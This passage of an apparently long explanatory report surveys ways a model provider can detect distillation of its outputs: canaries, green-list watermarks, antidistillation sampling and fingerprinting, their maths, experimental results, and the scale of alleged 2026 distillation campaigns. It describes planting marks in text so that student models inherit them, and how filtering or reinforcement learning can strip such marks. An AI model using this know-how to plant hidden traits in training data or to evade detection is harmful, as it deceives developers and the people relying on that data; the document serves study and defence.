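These p-values assume that the suspect, if innocent, would behave like the 100 comparison models. A real provider may not know which family the suspect belongs to or how its developer trained it. Drawing the code at random would not remove the need for this assumption, because four features with two forms each allow only 16 codes, and an innocent model would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the provider's code better than any other. Twenty features would allow about a million codes, but each question carries a preference about only one feature, so the student would see fewer examples of each. Whether a student would learn 20 faint preferences is an open question.

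When Li and colleagues score the same answers against other codes, the signal disappears, which they also count as evidence. But for any model with a high score, the signal would have to disappear on average, because their formula adds up the four features and reversing one reverses its contribution.

The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning, which weakened the superficial habits but left the preferred ways of solving problems almost unchanged after 1,024 training steps. Training designed to remove the mark reduced the effect to under two percentage points. A provider would also need to recognise when a customer is using its model as a judge and adjust the scores without being asked. Customers who use the same service to grade essays or compare products could also receive slightly wrong scores.

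### Canaries compared with watermarks

A canary's main advantage is that it can identify an account. Watermarks can carry a short message, but Sander and colleagues only partly recovered theirs from a student model, and Anthropic's mark contains nothing about the user. A provider can give every account its own number in the canary. If the suspect model then completes the equation with one account's number, the provider knows which account the text came from as well as whose model wrote it.

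If a provider plants a different number for each account, the numbers have to be longer, because a model could match any one of them by accident. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, each with its own random nine-digit number after the same left-hand side. A model that was not trained on the provider's outputs would have a probability of up to 2% of matching one of the million numbers in 20 attempts. With 15 digits, that limit falls to 2 in 100 million.

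Giving each account its own number also makes the canary harder to learn. If the developer in the trace-rewriting experiment had collected its traces evenly through 100 accounts, each account's equation would have appeared in only about five traces, and the student model would have seen 100 conflicting answers to the same question. A provider that suspects several accounts of working together could give them the same number, but the number would then identify only the group.

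Repetition matters less for a watermark than for a canary, since every marked token can add a little evidence even if no sentence occurs twice. But a canary can be detected with less marked text. The equation was easy to detect when a tenth of the traces contained it, while Chang and colleagues' gradient test, with a three-token window, did no better than chance when a tenth of the traces carried a watermark. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students and training settings. In the canary experiment, the other nine-tenths of the traces also came from the same teacher. If a developer mixed the teacher's traces with nine times as much text from elsewhere, the equation would appear in only 1% of the training set, and the paper reports no result for that case.

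Filtering is a greater danger to canaries than to watermarks. Developers routinely remove duplicates, wrong answers and odd passages to improve their data, and a filter for irrelevant text could remove every copy of a canary even if nobody suspected it was there. In the *TextSeal* experiment, by contrast, the traces that passed the quality checks still carried the watermark throughout. Facts about an invented subject are harder to filter out than a stray equation because they read like ordinary information.

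They are also more likely to mislead people. Google could protect its users by attaching the false results to words that nobody would type, and it added a safeguard that would remove a planted page if its query became even mildly popular. That worked because Google's own engineers entered the queries. A provider trying to detect distillation has to plant text in answers to questions the distiller will ask, and the distiller chooses those questions. Unless the provider already knows which accounts to suspect, honest customers will receive the planted text too.

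A meaningless equation in a hidden reasoning trace may do little harm, but the same equation in a program or a medical explanation could confuse readers. The rewritten traces in the experiment had more correct answers than the originals (91% against 89%), but the larger model that inserted the canary could also have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, so this doesn't show that the canary was harmless. A distortion-free watermark avoids the problem because it only selects among words the model might have written anyway.

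## Does antidistillation sampling produce evidence, or only protection?

Before writing each token, software that uses antidistillation sampling estimates how training on each possible choice would change a student model, and favours the choices with the effect the provider wants. With a watermark or a canary, the provider marks its text without this estimate and hopes that a student will learn the mark. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) used the method to make reasoning traces bad training material, which can protect a teacher but can't show that anyone copied from it. Xu and colleagues later used the method to add a mark that the provider can test for as evidence of copying, though this version offers little protection.

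### Predicting what a token will teach

The provider doesn't know which model the student will be, so it uses a proxy model. It also chooses a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and a loss ℓ, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse at the task.

For each candidate token x, the software needs Δ(x), the amount the loss would rise if the proxy trained on x for one small step. It adds λΔ(x) to the teacher's score for x and then samples as usual. With λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger λ favours tokens that would raise the loss more strongly, but it also degrades the teacher's answers more.

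Calculating Δ(x) directly would be far too slow. For each new token, the software would have to train a separate copy of the proxy on each of tens of thousands of candidates, then test every copy on the whole task. Savani and colleagues avoid this in two steps.

The first step replaces the training run with a multiplication. Training on x moves the proxy's weights by η∇log p(x), where η is the step size and ∇log p(x) is the gradient that makes x more likely. A second gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. For a small step, the total change in the loss is each weight's movement times its effect on the loss, added up over all the weights:

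Δ(x) ≈ η⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(x)⟩

The angle brackets denote this sum of products, called the inner product. Suppose a proxy had only two weights, and training on x would raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1. If the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 4 per unit of the second, training on x would raise the loss by (2 × 3) − (1 × 4) = 2, and so do harm. The step size is the same for every token, so the provider can treat it as part of λ.

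The provider can calculate ∇ℓ once and store it, but ∇log p(x) is still different for every candidate. The second step uses the fact that an inner product is the same in either order. It measures how much the loss rises when the weights move so as to favour x. It also measures how much more likely x becomes when the weights move so as to raise the loss. The provider therefore keeps two copies of the proxy, whose normal weights are θ. It shifts one copy slightly towards a higher loss and the other equally far towards a lower one, and compares their probabilities for x:

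⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(x)⟩ ≈ [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ − ε∇ℓ)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small number, 10⁻⁴ in the experiments. A token gets a high value if the slightly worse proxy assigns it a higher probability than the slightly better one. Running each copy once gives the probabilities of all candidate tokens, so generating each token takes two extra runs of the proxy, however large the vocabulary is.

### What it costs the teacher and the student

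Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter proxy from the Qwen family, and tested the traces on a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary traces scored 52%. Antidistillation sampling at a strength that lowered the teacher's score by about 4% lowered the student's score to as little as 40%. When they instead raised the temperature until the teacher's score fell by the same amount, the student still scored 52%, so random noise alone did not explain the effect.

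On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's score fell from 62% to about 45% at a setting where the teacher still scored 80%. When the teacher scored 70%, its traces no longer helped the student. In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Kolter (2025), a co-author, said the method was "not a practical approach yet", partly because the teacher loses so much accuracy.

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same teacher and student models. They also had GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the mathematics was right. The table gives averages over three runs.

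| Sampling method | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation, weakest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Antidistillation, second | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| Antidistillation, third | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Antidistillation, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

Without distillation, the student scored 43.5%. Only the strongest setting removed the whole benefit of the traces, and it lowered the teacher's score by 23 percentage points. The weakest setting gave no protection.

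The method did worse on the other two tests. On MMLU, the strongest setting cut the teacher's score to 62% but left the student at 44%, far above the 26% it scored without distillation. On MATH, none of the four settings made a clear difference to the student's score. Dao and colleagues may have fine-tuned their students differently from Savani and colleagues, which could explain part of the difference in results. Either way, a provider can't count on the original results carrying over to another developer's training.

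### Why a weak student is not evidence

If the suspect is poor at mathematics, the provider can't conclude that it trained on protected traces, since small size, bad data or a short training run would have the same effect. The provider would have to know how well the suspect would have done without the teacher's text, and Zhang and colleagues say nobody outside the developer's company can know that. Savani and colleagues' method also has no secret key. It favours whichever tokens harm the proxy, so there are no equally likely alternatives to compare the result with, and therefore no p-value.

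Developers' own quality checks make the problem worse. A developer that finds its model has declined after training on the traces will probably throw them away, so the models that reach the public would mostly be those the protection failed to harm.

### Aiming at a green list instead

The method works for any goal that the provider can express as a number, not only harming the student. In antidistillation fingerprinting, Xu and colleagues use it to favour tokens that would make a student more likely to write green tokens.

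The green list S again depends on the key and the watermark window. Let q_t be the probability that the proxy gives to token t, and let L be the total probability it gives to all the green tokens. The software wants tokens that would raise L if the proxy trained on them. By the same reasoning as before, each token's value is the inner product of ∇log q_t and ∇L. But the green list changes at every position, so the provider can't calculate ∇L once and store it. Xu and colleagues therefore work with the proxy's scores instead of its weights:

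1. If the score of token i rises slightly, L changes at the rate q_i(1[i in S] − L), where 1[i in S] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Raising a green token's score increases L, and raising a red token's score reduces it.
2. Training on token t raises its own score in proportion to 1 − q_t, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.
3. Multiplying the changes in step 2 by the rates in step 1 and adding them up gives q_t(1[t in S] − L), minus a sum that is the same whichever token t is.
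4. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the software can ignore that sum.

The adjustment is therefore:

Δ_t = q_t(1[t in S] − L)

The teacher's software multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the token's score. This needs only one extra run of the proxy per token. The shortcut assumes that training can move every score equally easily and independently of the others. Xu and colleagues prove that this is exactly true if training changes only the proxy's last layer, but it is an approximation if training changes the whole network.

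In the earlier weather example, the model gave "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.1. Suppose the proxy gives the same probabilities, and "overcast" and "windy" are green, so L is 0.4. The adjustments are −0.24 for "grey", 0.18 for "overcast" and 0.06 for "windy". An ordinary green list would raise "overcast" and "windy" by the same amount, whereas this method favours the green token to which a student would already give a higher probability.

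Fingerprinting also does less damage than green lists where one token is much more likely than the others. Green lists with δ = 5 and fingerprinting with λ = 64 both left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on GSM8K. If the teacher and the proxy both give a red token a probability of 99% and a green one 1%, then at temperature 1, δ = 5 raises the green token's chance to 60%, which would often ruin a calculation. Fingerprinting with λ = 64 raises it only to about 3.5%.

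However, the push is overwhelming when several words are plausible. Under the published formula, λ = 64 makes "overcast" practically certain in the weather example, so fingerprinting is far from distortion-free.

### From a green rate to a p-value

To test a suspect, the provider collects n truncated passages of its teacher's text and looks at what the suspect would write next. In an open-weight test, the provider reads the total probability that the suspect assigns to green tokens after each passage. In a text-only test, the suspect writes one token per passage, and the provider counts the green ones. The average over all passages is the observed green rate, g.

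If the suspect was never exposed to the marked text, g should be close to γ, the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits how often g could be this high by chance:

p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 0.50 and the suspect has a green rate of 0.51 over 50,000 passages. The exponent is −2 × 50,000 × 0.01², or −10, so p is at most about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the rate were 0.505, the bound would rise to about 0.08, because halving the excess over γ divides the exponent by four.

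The bound is conservative. In a text-only test, an excess of 500 green tokens in 50,000 is about 4.5 standard deviations. Under the normal distribution, the probability of an excess at least that large is about 4 in a million, less than a tenth of the bound. This error is the safer one for a provider that wants to accuse someone, because it understates the evidence.

Like the p-values for ordinary watermarks, the bound requires a randomly drawn key but no innocent models for comparison. Each passage must also end in a different watermark window, so that each has its own green list. Xu and colleagues cut their passages from marked text, which an innocent model could copy from, but scoring each window only once should prevent most of this copying.

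### Results on mathematics, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared fingerprinting with ordinary green lists on 7,473 GSM8K problems, 8,192 conversation prompts from OASST1, and 674 programming tasks from MBPP. They used a two-token window and γ = 0.5. At each level of quality in the teacher's output, fingerprinting generally left a stronger mark than green lists on all three kinds of text, whether the student was the same model as the proxy or came from another family.

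These were unknown-text tests, but they were fairly easy because the provider tested each student on fresh answers to the same prompts that the student's training text had answered. A real provider would have to guess those prompts, and Chang and colleagues found with a different test that a mark can be almost undetectable if the guess is poor. The text-only version also requires the suspect to continue tens of thousands of unfinished passages by one token each, which a chat service may not allow.

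When the provider had the exact training text, both methods left much stronger marks, and fingerprinting lost some of its advantage. The two methods were about equal on code, and also on mathematics when the student and the proxy came from different model families.

In their main example, Xu and colleagues report that fingerprinting lowered the p-value on GSM8K from 0.09 to 0.01 at equal teacher accuracy. That is still weak evidence, since 0.01 is ten times the strictest false-positive rate in Chang and colleagues' trials. The two marks also differ less than their p-values do. If both tests scored the same number of passages, the formula implies that the fingerprinted student's excess of green tokens was only about 1.4 times the other student's.

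A longer test could give stronger evidence. If the excess stayed the same, doubling the number of passages would square the p-value, from 0.01 to 0.0001. But every added passage must end in a new window, and the excess may be smaller after windows that were rare in the student's training text.

A stronger mark gave better evidence but lowered the teacher's accuracy more. With λ = 140, the teacher scored 67% on GSM8K, while the same model scored about 89% with ordinary sampling in Dao and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on fingerprinted traces and 100 on the same teacher's unmarked traces. The hardest case was a text-only, unknown-text test of students from a different model family than the proxy. There, they could detect 55% of the fingerprinted students without flagging any of the others. With green lists at a similar teacher accuracy, they could detect 24%.

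With only 100 innocent students, the true false-positive rate could be about 3%, and the researchers found the threshold from these same results instead of fixing it beforehand. At every threshold, the share of innocent students flagged stayed below the bound, as it should with valid p-values, although 100 students are too few to confirm this for rates much below 1%.

Xu and colleagues also tried λ = 256, which left the teacher with 52% accuracy, and fine-tuned students in several ways, such as adjusting all the weights or training on a compressed model. Fingerprinting remained stronger than green lists throughout, partly because the green lists did so badly. Their average p-values in the text-only tests were between about 0.2 and 0.8, even though their teacher scored only 47%.

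No provider would accept such losses for all its customers. Xu and colleagues suggest switching the mark on only for requests that look like distillation attempts. The provider would then have to recognise distillers' accounts in advance, as it would with a harmful canary.

Fingerprinting also leaves the teacher's traces useful for training a copy. When the student was the same model as the proxy, even a strong fingerprint hardly reduced what the student learned. This makes the fingerprint harder for a developer to notice, but it also means the fingerprint doesn't help a provider stop distillation.

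### Strange text and slow answers

Antidistillation sampling often leaves visible oddities in a trace, and Savani and colleagues print several examples. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, the teacher solved a problem about saving up for a wallet and then called the girl in it "Stingy Betty". At 71%, a trace about selling paintings began by repeating the word "fiber" many times and stating that the model's main role was to provide XML-RPC requests (a format for messages between programs), but it went on to solve the problem correctly. At 28%, a trace was mostly broken English and Chinese fragments, but the final answer was right.

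The accuracy measurement misses some of this damage. After the trace, the software adds the words "Final Answer" and the teacher fills in the result, so the teacher can be marked correct even when no customer could follow its trace.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 59% of an average antidistillation trace had no meaningful content, but this was at extreme settings that cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 89% to between 11% and 39%. At milder settings, a developer would find fewer obvious signs, but both Hartman's and Dao's teams found that students recovered some accuracy when the developer selected or filtered the traces.

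The extra runs of the proxy also take time and memory. In Dao and colleagues' test, a batch of 64 answers took 89 seconds instead of 26, and peak memory use almost doubled. The teacher produced 465 tokens a second instead of 829. Together, the times and speeds imply that its answers were also nearly twice as long. The proxy was almost half the size of the teacher, so the relative increase in time and memory would be smaller if the same proxy were used with a much larger teacher.

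### Newer ways to protect a trace

Dao and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by using the proxy only in advance, to train a small add-on called a conflict-aware logit adapter, which adjusts the teacher's scores for the next token. The proxy shows where a student's imitation is most fragile, and the adapter learns to shift probability between likely tokens at those points. They also train the adapter to keep the teacher's text close to normal. When these two goals conflict, the training rule gives disrupting imitation enough extra weight to preserve some protection.

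A batch took 32 seconds with the adapter. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about 80%, students scored 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling, and the fluency ratings were 88 and 65, respectively. In a blind check of traces for 50 problems, 36 were fully valid with the adapter and 31 with antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hartman and colleagues delete sentences from the teacher's finished trace instead of changing how it samples. They look for thought anchors, sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, by measuring how much the model attends to each sentence when it writes much later ones. They then delete between 5 and 30 sentences, starting with expressions of doubt such as "Wait, I made a mistake", followed by plans and self-checks. They keep the problem statement and the final answer.

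The deletions can't lower the teacher's accuracy, because the teacher has already answered, and students generally learned less as the number of deletions rose. But deletions can also make the trace less readable. On GSM8K, where traces are fairly short, a judge model's rating for coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.89 to 3.12 after ten deletions and to 1.73 after fifteen. On the harder problems of MATH, five deletions lowered the rating only from 4.62 to 4.34.

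Hartman and colleagues also describe lossless anti-distillation sampling, another 2026 method, in which similar prompts from different accounts share random numbers. No single user notices a difference, but a developer that collects answers through many accounts presumably gets less variety.

Neither the adapter nor the deletions depend on a secret key, so any habit a student inherits from them, such as never expressing doubt, would be weak evidence.

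### What reinforcement learning does to the protection

All of these experiments tested students straight after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is misleading because a serious developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning. They distilled two small students on ordinary and protected traces, then applied reinforcement learning to them. The teacher lost 10% of its accuracy under weak protection and 30% under moderate protection. The table shows the students' average scores on three mathematics tests.

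| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before | Qwen 0.5B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Weak protection | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderate protection | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the effect of the protection, but it also left almost no benefit from distillation for the protection to prevent. Afterward, the student trained on ordinary traces scored only 0.3 percentage points higher than one that had never seen the teacher's text.

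The Llama student is the more informative case because distillation gave it a lasting gain of 3.6 points. The protection worked there, as students trained on protected traces finished two to three points below the student trained without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may have had a worse teacher, and they accept that the method can sometimes work. Their title is too strong for this defence, at least on the evidence from two small students. Their objection that the defence makes the teacher less accurate is more convincing, since it had no noticeable effect on the Llama student until the teacher had lost at least 10% of its accuracy.

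Xu and colleagues tested their fingerprint only straight after fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether it would survive reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues' results for ordinary watermarks suggest that a light round of reinforcement learning would weaken it less than further fine-tuning on unmarked text would.

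## How much generated text must the student have been trained on?

The experiments give very different answers, partly because people quote three different quantities as if they were the same: the amount of marked text the student was trained on, that text's share of all the training text, and the amount of the suspect's output the provider has to score. In Sander and colleagues' open-weight test on fresh text, the student trained on 14 million tokens, of which 5% (about 700,000) carried the mark, and the test scored 225,000 of the student's predictions. That one result could be quoted as "5%", "700,000 tokens" or "225,000 tokens".

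### How many tokens the provider must score

The bound that Xu and colleagues use for fingerprinting works for any test that counts green tokens in independently drawn lists. If the suspect picks green tokens at a rate ε (epsilon) above chance over n scored tokens, the p-value is at most exp(−2nε²). Solving for n gives the number of tokens that guarantees a chosen p-value:

n = ln(1/p) / (2ε²)

For a p-value of one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so an excess of one percentage point requires about 69,000 scored tokens. An excess of a tenth of a point requires about 6.9 million, and a hundredth of a point about 690 million. Halving the excess quadruples the number of tokens required. A stricter p-value increases the number much less, since going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

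For an excess of one percentage point, the less cautious normal approximation gives about 56,000 tokens if half the vocabulary is green and 42,000 if a quarter is. Like the more cautious estimate, it is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the excess quadruples the number of tokens needed.

In a text-only test, the suspect model has to generate more text than this, because the provider discards repeated and unpromising tokens. Sander and colleagues kept 600,000 of about 1.5 million tokens. At that rate, scoring 6.9 million tokens would require generating about 17 million, or 170,000 answers of 100 tokens each. The smallest distillation campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) involved about as many exchanges, so the suspect's developer might well notice the test.

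The excess of green tokens depends on how many of the scored tokens follow a watermark window that the student learned, and on how strongly it learned them. Suppose a tenth of the tokens follow such a window, and the student picks green 2 percentage points more often there. The overall excess is then 0.2 points, which takes 1.7 million scored tokens to detect. A provider that could recognise the learned windows and score only the tokens that follow them would need 17,000 tokens, picked from about 170,000. Real filters do much worse because the provider doesn't know exactly which windows the student learned.

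More marked training text raises the excess, though perhaps not in proportion. When Sander and colleagues doubled the marked share from 5% to 10%, the average p-value in the open-weight test fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. Converting both to standard deviations suggests the excess grew by about two thirds. The 10⁻⁶ comes from a test in which one in a thousand of the scored texts had been in the training set, but this should make little difference. If the excess shrank in proportion to the share, a student with a marked share of 0.5% would need 100 times as many scored tokens as one with 5%, or about 22 million.

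### Why more scoring stops helping

The formula assumes that the provider can always find more tokens with the same excess, but the supply runs out. A valid test scores each combination of window and token only once, and the student learned only the windows in its marked training text. The common windows turn up early in the test, and later text mostly contains windows that the provider has already scored or that the student never learned.

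Scoring windows that the student never learned weakens the result, because they add chance variation but no excess. If a provider scores all the useful tokens and then three times as many useless ones, the excess measured in standard deviations falls by half. Sander and colleagues found that their p-values levelled off, and that scoring more tokens in the open-weight test brought no significant improvement.

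Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, show how quickly a small text runs out. They put a watermark into the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test with about 112,000 tokens, and trained models on the marked questions. With all three window lengths they tried, the student picked green tokens about 53% of the time instead of 50%. The number of different combinations they could score made the difference:

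| Watermark window | Tokens left to score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed green list) | 5,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 token | 28,000 | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 2 tokens | 47,000 | 10⁻³⁹ |

This reverses the earlier finding that shorter windows leave a more detectable mark. Short windows recur more often, which helps when the provider has to find the mark in text the student has not seen. When the provider holds a small text that the student trained on, a longer window provides more separate pieces of evidence.

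The number of scorable tokens also limits how faint a mark the test can find. With 47,000 scorable tokens, the bound can't give a p-value of one in a million unless the excess is at least 1.2 percentage points. The limit is stricter if the suspect divides text into tokens differently from the teacher. In that case, Sander and colleagues recommend scoring only tokens that both vocabularies contain, which leaves fewer to score. Their own experiment used the same vocabulary throughout.

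### Marked text diluted in pretraining

Most of the tests described so far were for marks in a fine-tuning set, which is small. The benchmark experiment is more informative about pretraining, where marked text would be a tiny part of an enormous dataset. Its purpose was to let the makers of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) check whether a developer had trained a model on the questions, which would make the model's score meaningless.

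The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model reword the questions of three benchmarks while applying a strong green-list watermark, with a separate key for each benchmark. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, in 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. In 4, 8 or 16 of those steps, they used benchmark questions instead of ordinary web text. Afterwards they ran the open-weight, known-text test on the questions.

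| Batches of benchmark text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

The three benchmarks shared four batches, which made up 0.04% of the training text. So a mark can be detected at less than a hundredth of the 5% or 10% share used in the fine-tuning experiments with unknown text. At four batches, MMLU, the largest of the benchmarks, gave by far the strongest evidence.

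The mark was clear roughly when training had improved the model's scores. Four batches raised them by 3–5 percentage points, eight by about 10, and sixteen by 18–25. Smaller models needed more repetition. To gain about six points on MMLU, a model with 135 million parameters needed sixteen batches, one with 360 million needed eight, and one with a billion needed four. The p-value was around 10⁻⁵ in each case. If the trend continues, a much larger model could pick up a mark from fewer repetitions, but results from three small models are limited evidence for this.

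Detection was easier in this experiment than it would be for a provider. The researchers had the weights and the exact marked text, and the model saw every question at least four times. They also put the marked text in separate batches, so each of those training steps used only marked text. A developer would normally mix such text with other documents, which might make it harder to detect.

Repetition is not essential, at least with a different kind of test. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, detected benchmarks that a model had seen only once. They reworded every question several times, using a different watermark key each time, then put one version into the training text and kept the others private. On average, a model that trained on the published version should find it slightly easier to predict than the private ones, and a model that never saw it should not.

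The test needs the suspect model's token probabilities but not its weights. For each question, it subtracts the average difficulty of the private versions from the difficulty of the published version, then checks whether the average difference across the benchmark is negative. Comparing versions of the same question removes most of the variation that makes ordinary membership inference weak. Five membership inference methods did no better than guessing on the same model.

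The researchers took an already pretrained model with a billion parameters and trained it on another 6.7 billion tokens. Each of the four benchmarks made up less than 0.001% of that, or fewer than 67,000 tokens. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. Without a watermark in the rewording, they were between 18 and 210 times larger, so the mark helped, but most of the benefit on some benchmarks came from the paired comparison. (The paper describes the improvement as at least a hundredfold on every benchmark, which its own figures don't support.)

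The amount of marked text did not predict the result very well. In a second trial, 500 scientific abstracts (about 105,000 tokens) gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹², while 44 newsletter articles (about 95,000 tokens) gave only 0.002. The kind of text and the number of separate comparisons it allows evidently matter a great deal.

A provider that logs its teacher's prompts and answers could adapt this method to distillation. It would have the teacher answer the logged prompts again under decoy keys, then check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the original answers than to the new ones. Nobody seems to have tried this on a distilled student.

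### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the smallest amounts that gave a clear result. The instruction data come from Sander and colleagues' original experiment, and the mathematics traces from Chang and colleagues' gradient test with a three-token window. The last two rows come from the pretraining experiments.

| Training text | Marked text | Marked share | What the provider had | Result |
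|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 14 million tokens | 140,000 tokens | 1% | Weights and training text | p below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Instructions, 14 million tokens | 140,000 tokens | 1% | Suspect's answers and training text | p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Instructions, 14 million tokens | 700,000 tokens | 5% | Weights | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Instructions, 14 million tokens | 1.4 million tokens | About 10% | Suspect's answers | p below 10⁻⁵ |
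| Mathematics, 1,900 traces | About 1,400 traces | 75% | Suspect's answers | Over 90% of students detected, with 1% false positives |
| Pretraining, 10 billion tokens | 325,000 tokens, repeated at least 4 times | Under 0.03% | Weights and training text | p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Further pretraining, 6.7 billion tokens | Under 67,000 tokens, seen once | Under 0.001% | Token probabilities and training text | p from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

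The smallest and largest shares in the table differ by a factor of about 75,000, so there is no single share at which distillation becomes detectable. Having the training text makes far more difference than anything else in the table, and every result below 5% depends on it.

The fine-tuning experiments also can't show whether the share of marked text in the training set matters more than the amount. Sander and colleagues kept the training set at 14 million tokens, and Chang and colleagues kept it at 1,900 traces, so the share and the amount always rose together. A student trained on 140 million tokens, 1% of them marked, sees as much marked text as one trained on 14 million tokens, 10% of them marked. Neither team tested whether its mark would be as easy to find in the first student as in the second.

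Rastogi and colleagues varied the total amount of training text while keeping the marked text the same. Their evidence weakened as they added other text, but hardly changed between 4 and 6 billion tokens. This fits the idea that a student learns the mark window by window, and that text on other subjects does little to overwrite it because it shares few windows with the marked text. If that also holds for fine-tuning, a large amount of marked text could remain detectable even as a small share of the training data. The evidence for this comes from one small model and a fairly narrow range of training-set sizes.

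### How much text the alleged campaigns collected

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures should not be added together.

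Anthropic's February account doesn't say how long the exchanges were, or how much other text the companies used for training. Turning the figures into shares therefore takes some guesswork. The next table assumes that:

- each exchange produced 1,000 tokens of text by Claude. The instructions and answers in Sander and colleagues' experiment averaged about 140 tokens per pair, but a long reasoning trace can run to several thousand.
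- the developer used all of this text, once, to train a single model.
- the model's fine-tuning set contained another 10 billion tokens from elsewhere, or its pretraining set another 20 trillion.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Share if used in fine-tuning | Share if used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 million | 1.5% | 0.0007% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 25% | 0.02% |
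| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 57% | 0.06% |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 74% | 0.14% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 94% | 0.75% |

The fine-tuning shares depend heavily on the assumptions. With 100 billion tokens of other text instead of 10 billion, Moonshot's share would fall from 25% to about 3%, and DeepSeek's to 0.15%. The true shares are also probably lower than those in the table because not every exchange becomes training text. Developers discard poor answers, and Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student trained only on grades would not acquire a text watermark. Anthropic also describes resellers that mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests, which makes the traffic harder to count.

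The absolute amounts are far larger than those in the experiments. Even the 150 million tokens in the DeepSeek row are about 1,000 times the amount of marked text that was enough for the known-text tests on instruction data. On Alibaba's busiest alleged day, Claude would have written about 3 billion tokens, about 200 times the entire training set used in those tests.

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, after all of the alleged campaigns in the table, so the text they collected presumably carried no watermark. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic could now find its watermark in these companies' models. They are mainly useful for estimating what trace a similar campaign would leave today.

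Such a campaign might also be smaller. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data distillers collect by around 90–99%. A cut of that size would reduce the largest alleged campaign to between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges. On the same assumptions, those exchanges would still make up 13–60% of a fine-tuning set.

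If Anthropic kept the answers it sent to the accounts it identified, it could run known-text tests, which need the least marked text. All four companies have published the weights of at least some of their models, so the open-weight version of these tests would sometimes be possible. For a fine-tuned model, most of the shares in the table are above the 1% that was enough in that kind of test.

But no experiment described here comes close to the scale of these cases. The instruction-tuning set had 14 million tokens, about 700 times fewer than the 10 billion assumed for a commercial model. The students had at most 13 billion parameters, and a frontier model usually goes through much more training after it has been trained on generated text. A larger model might learn the mark more readily, but later training might hide it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

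The gap is wider for pretraining. The two experiments used models with a billion parameters and about 10 billion training tokens or fewer, some 2,000 times fewer than the assumed 20 trillion. Both also gave the tester the exact marked text. No one seems to have published a test of whether a provider without that text, or with access only to the suspect's answers, could detect a watermark when marked text made up less than 1% of the pretraining set. By the formula, detecting an excess of 0.01 percentage points would take 690 million scored tokens, and the provider would probably run out of useful windows long before that.

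## What does a positive result prove, and what else could explain it?

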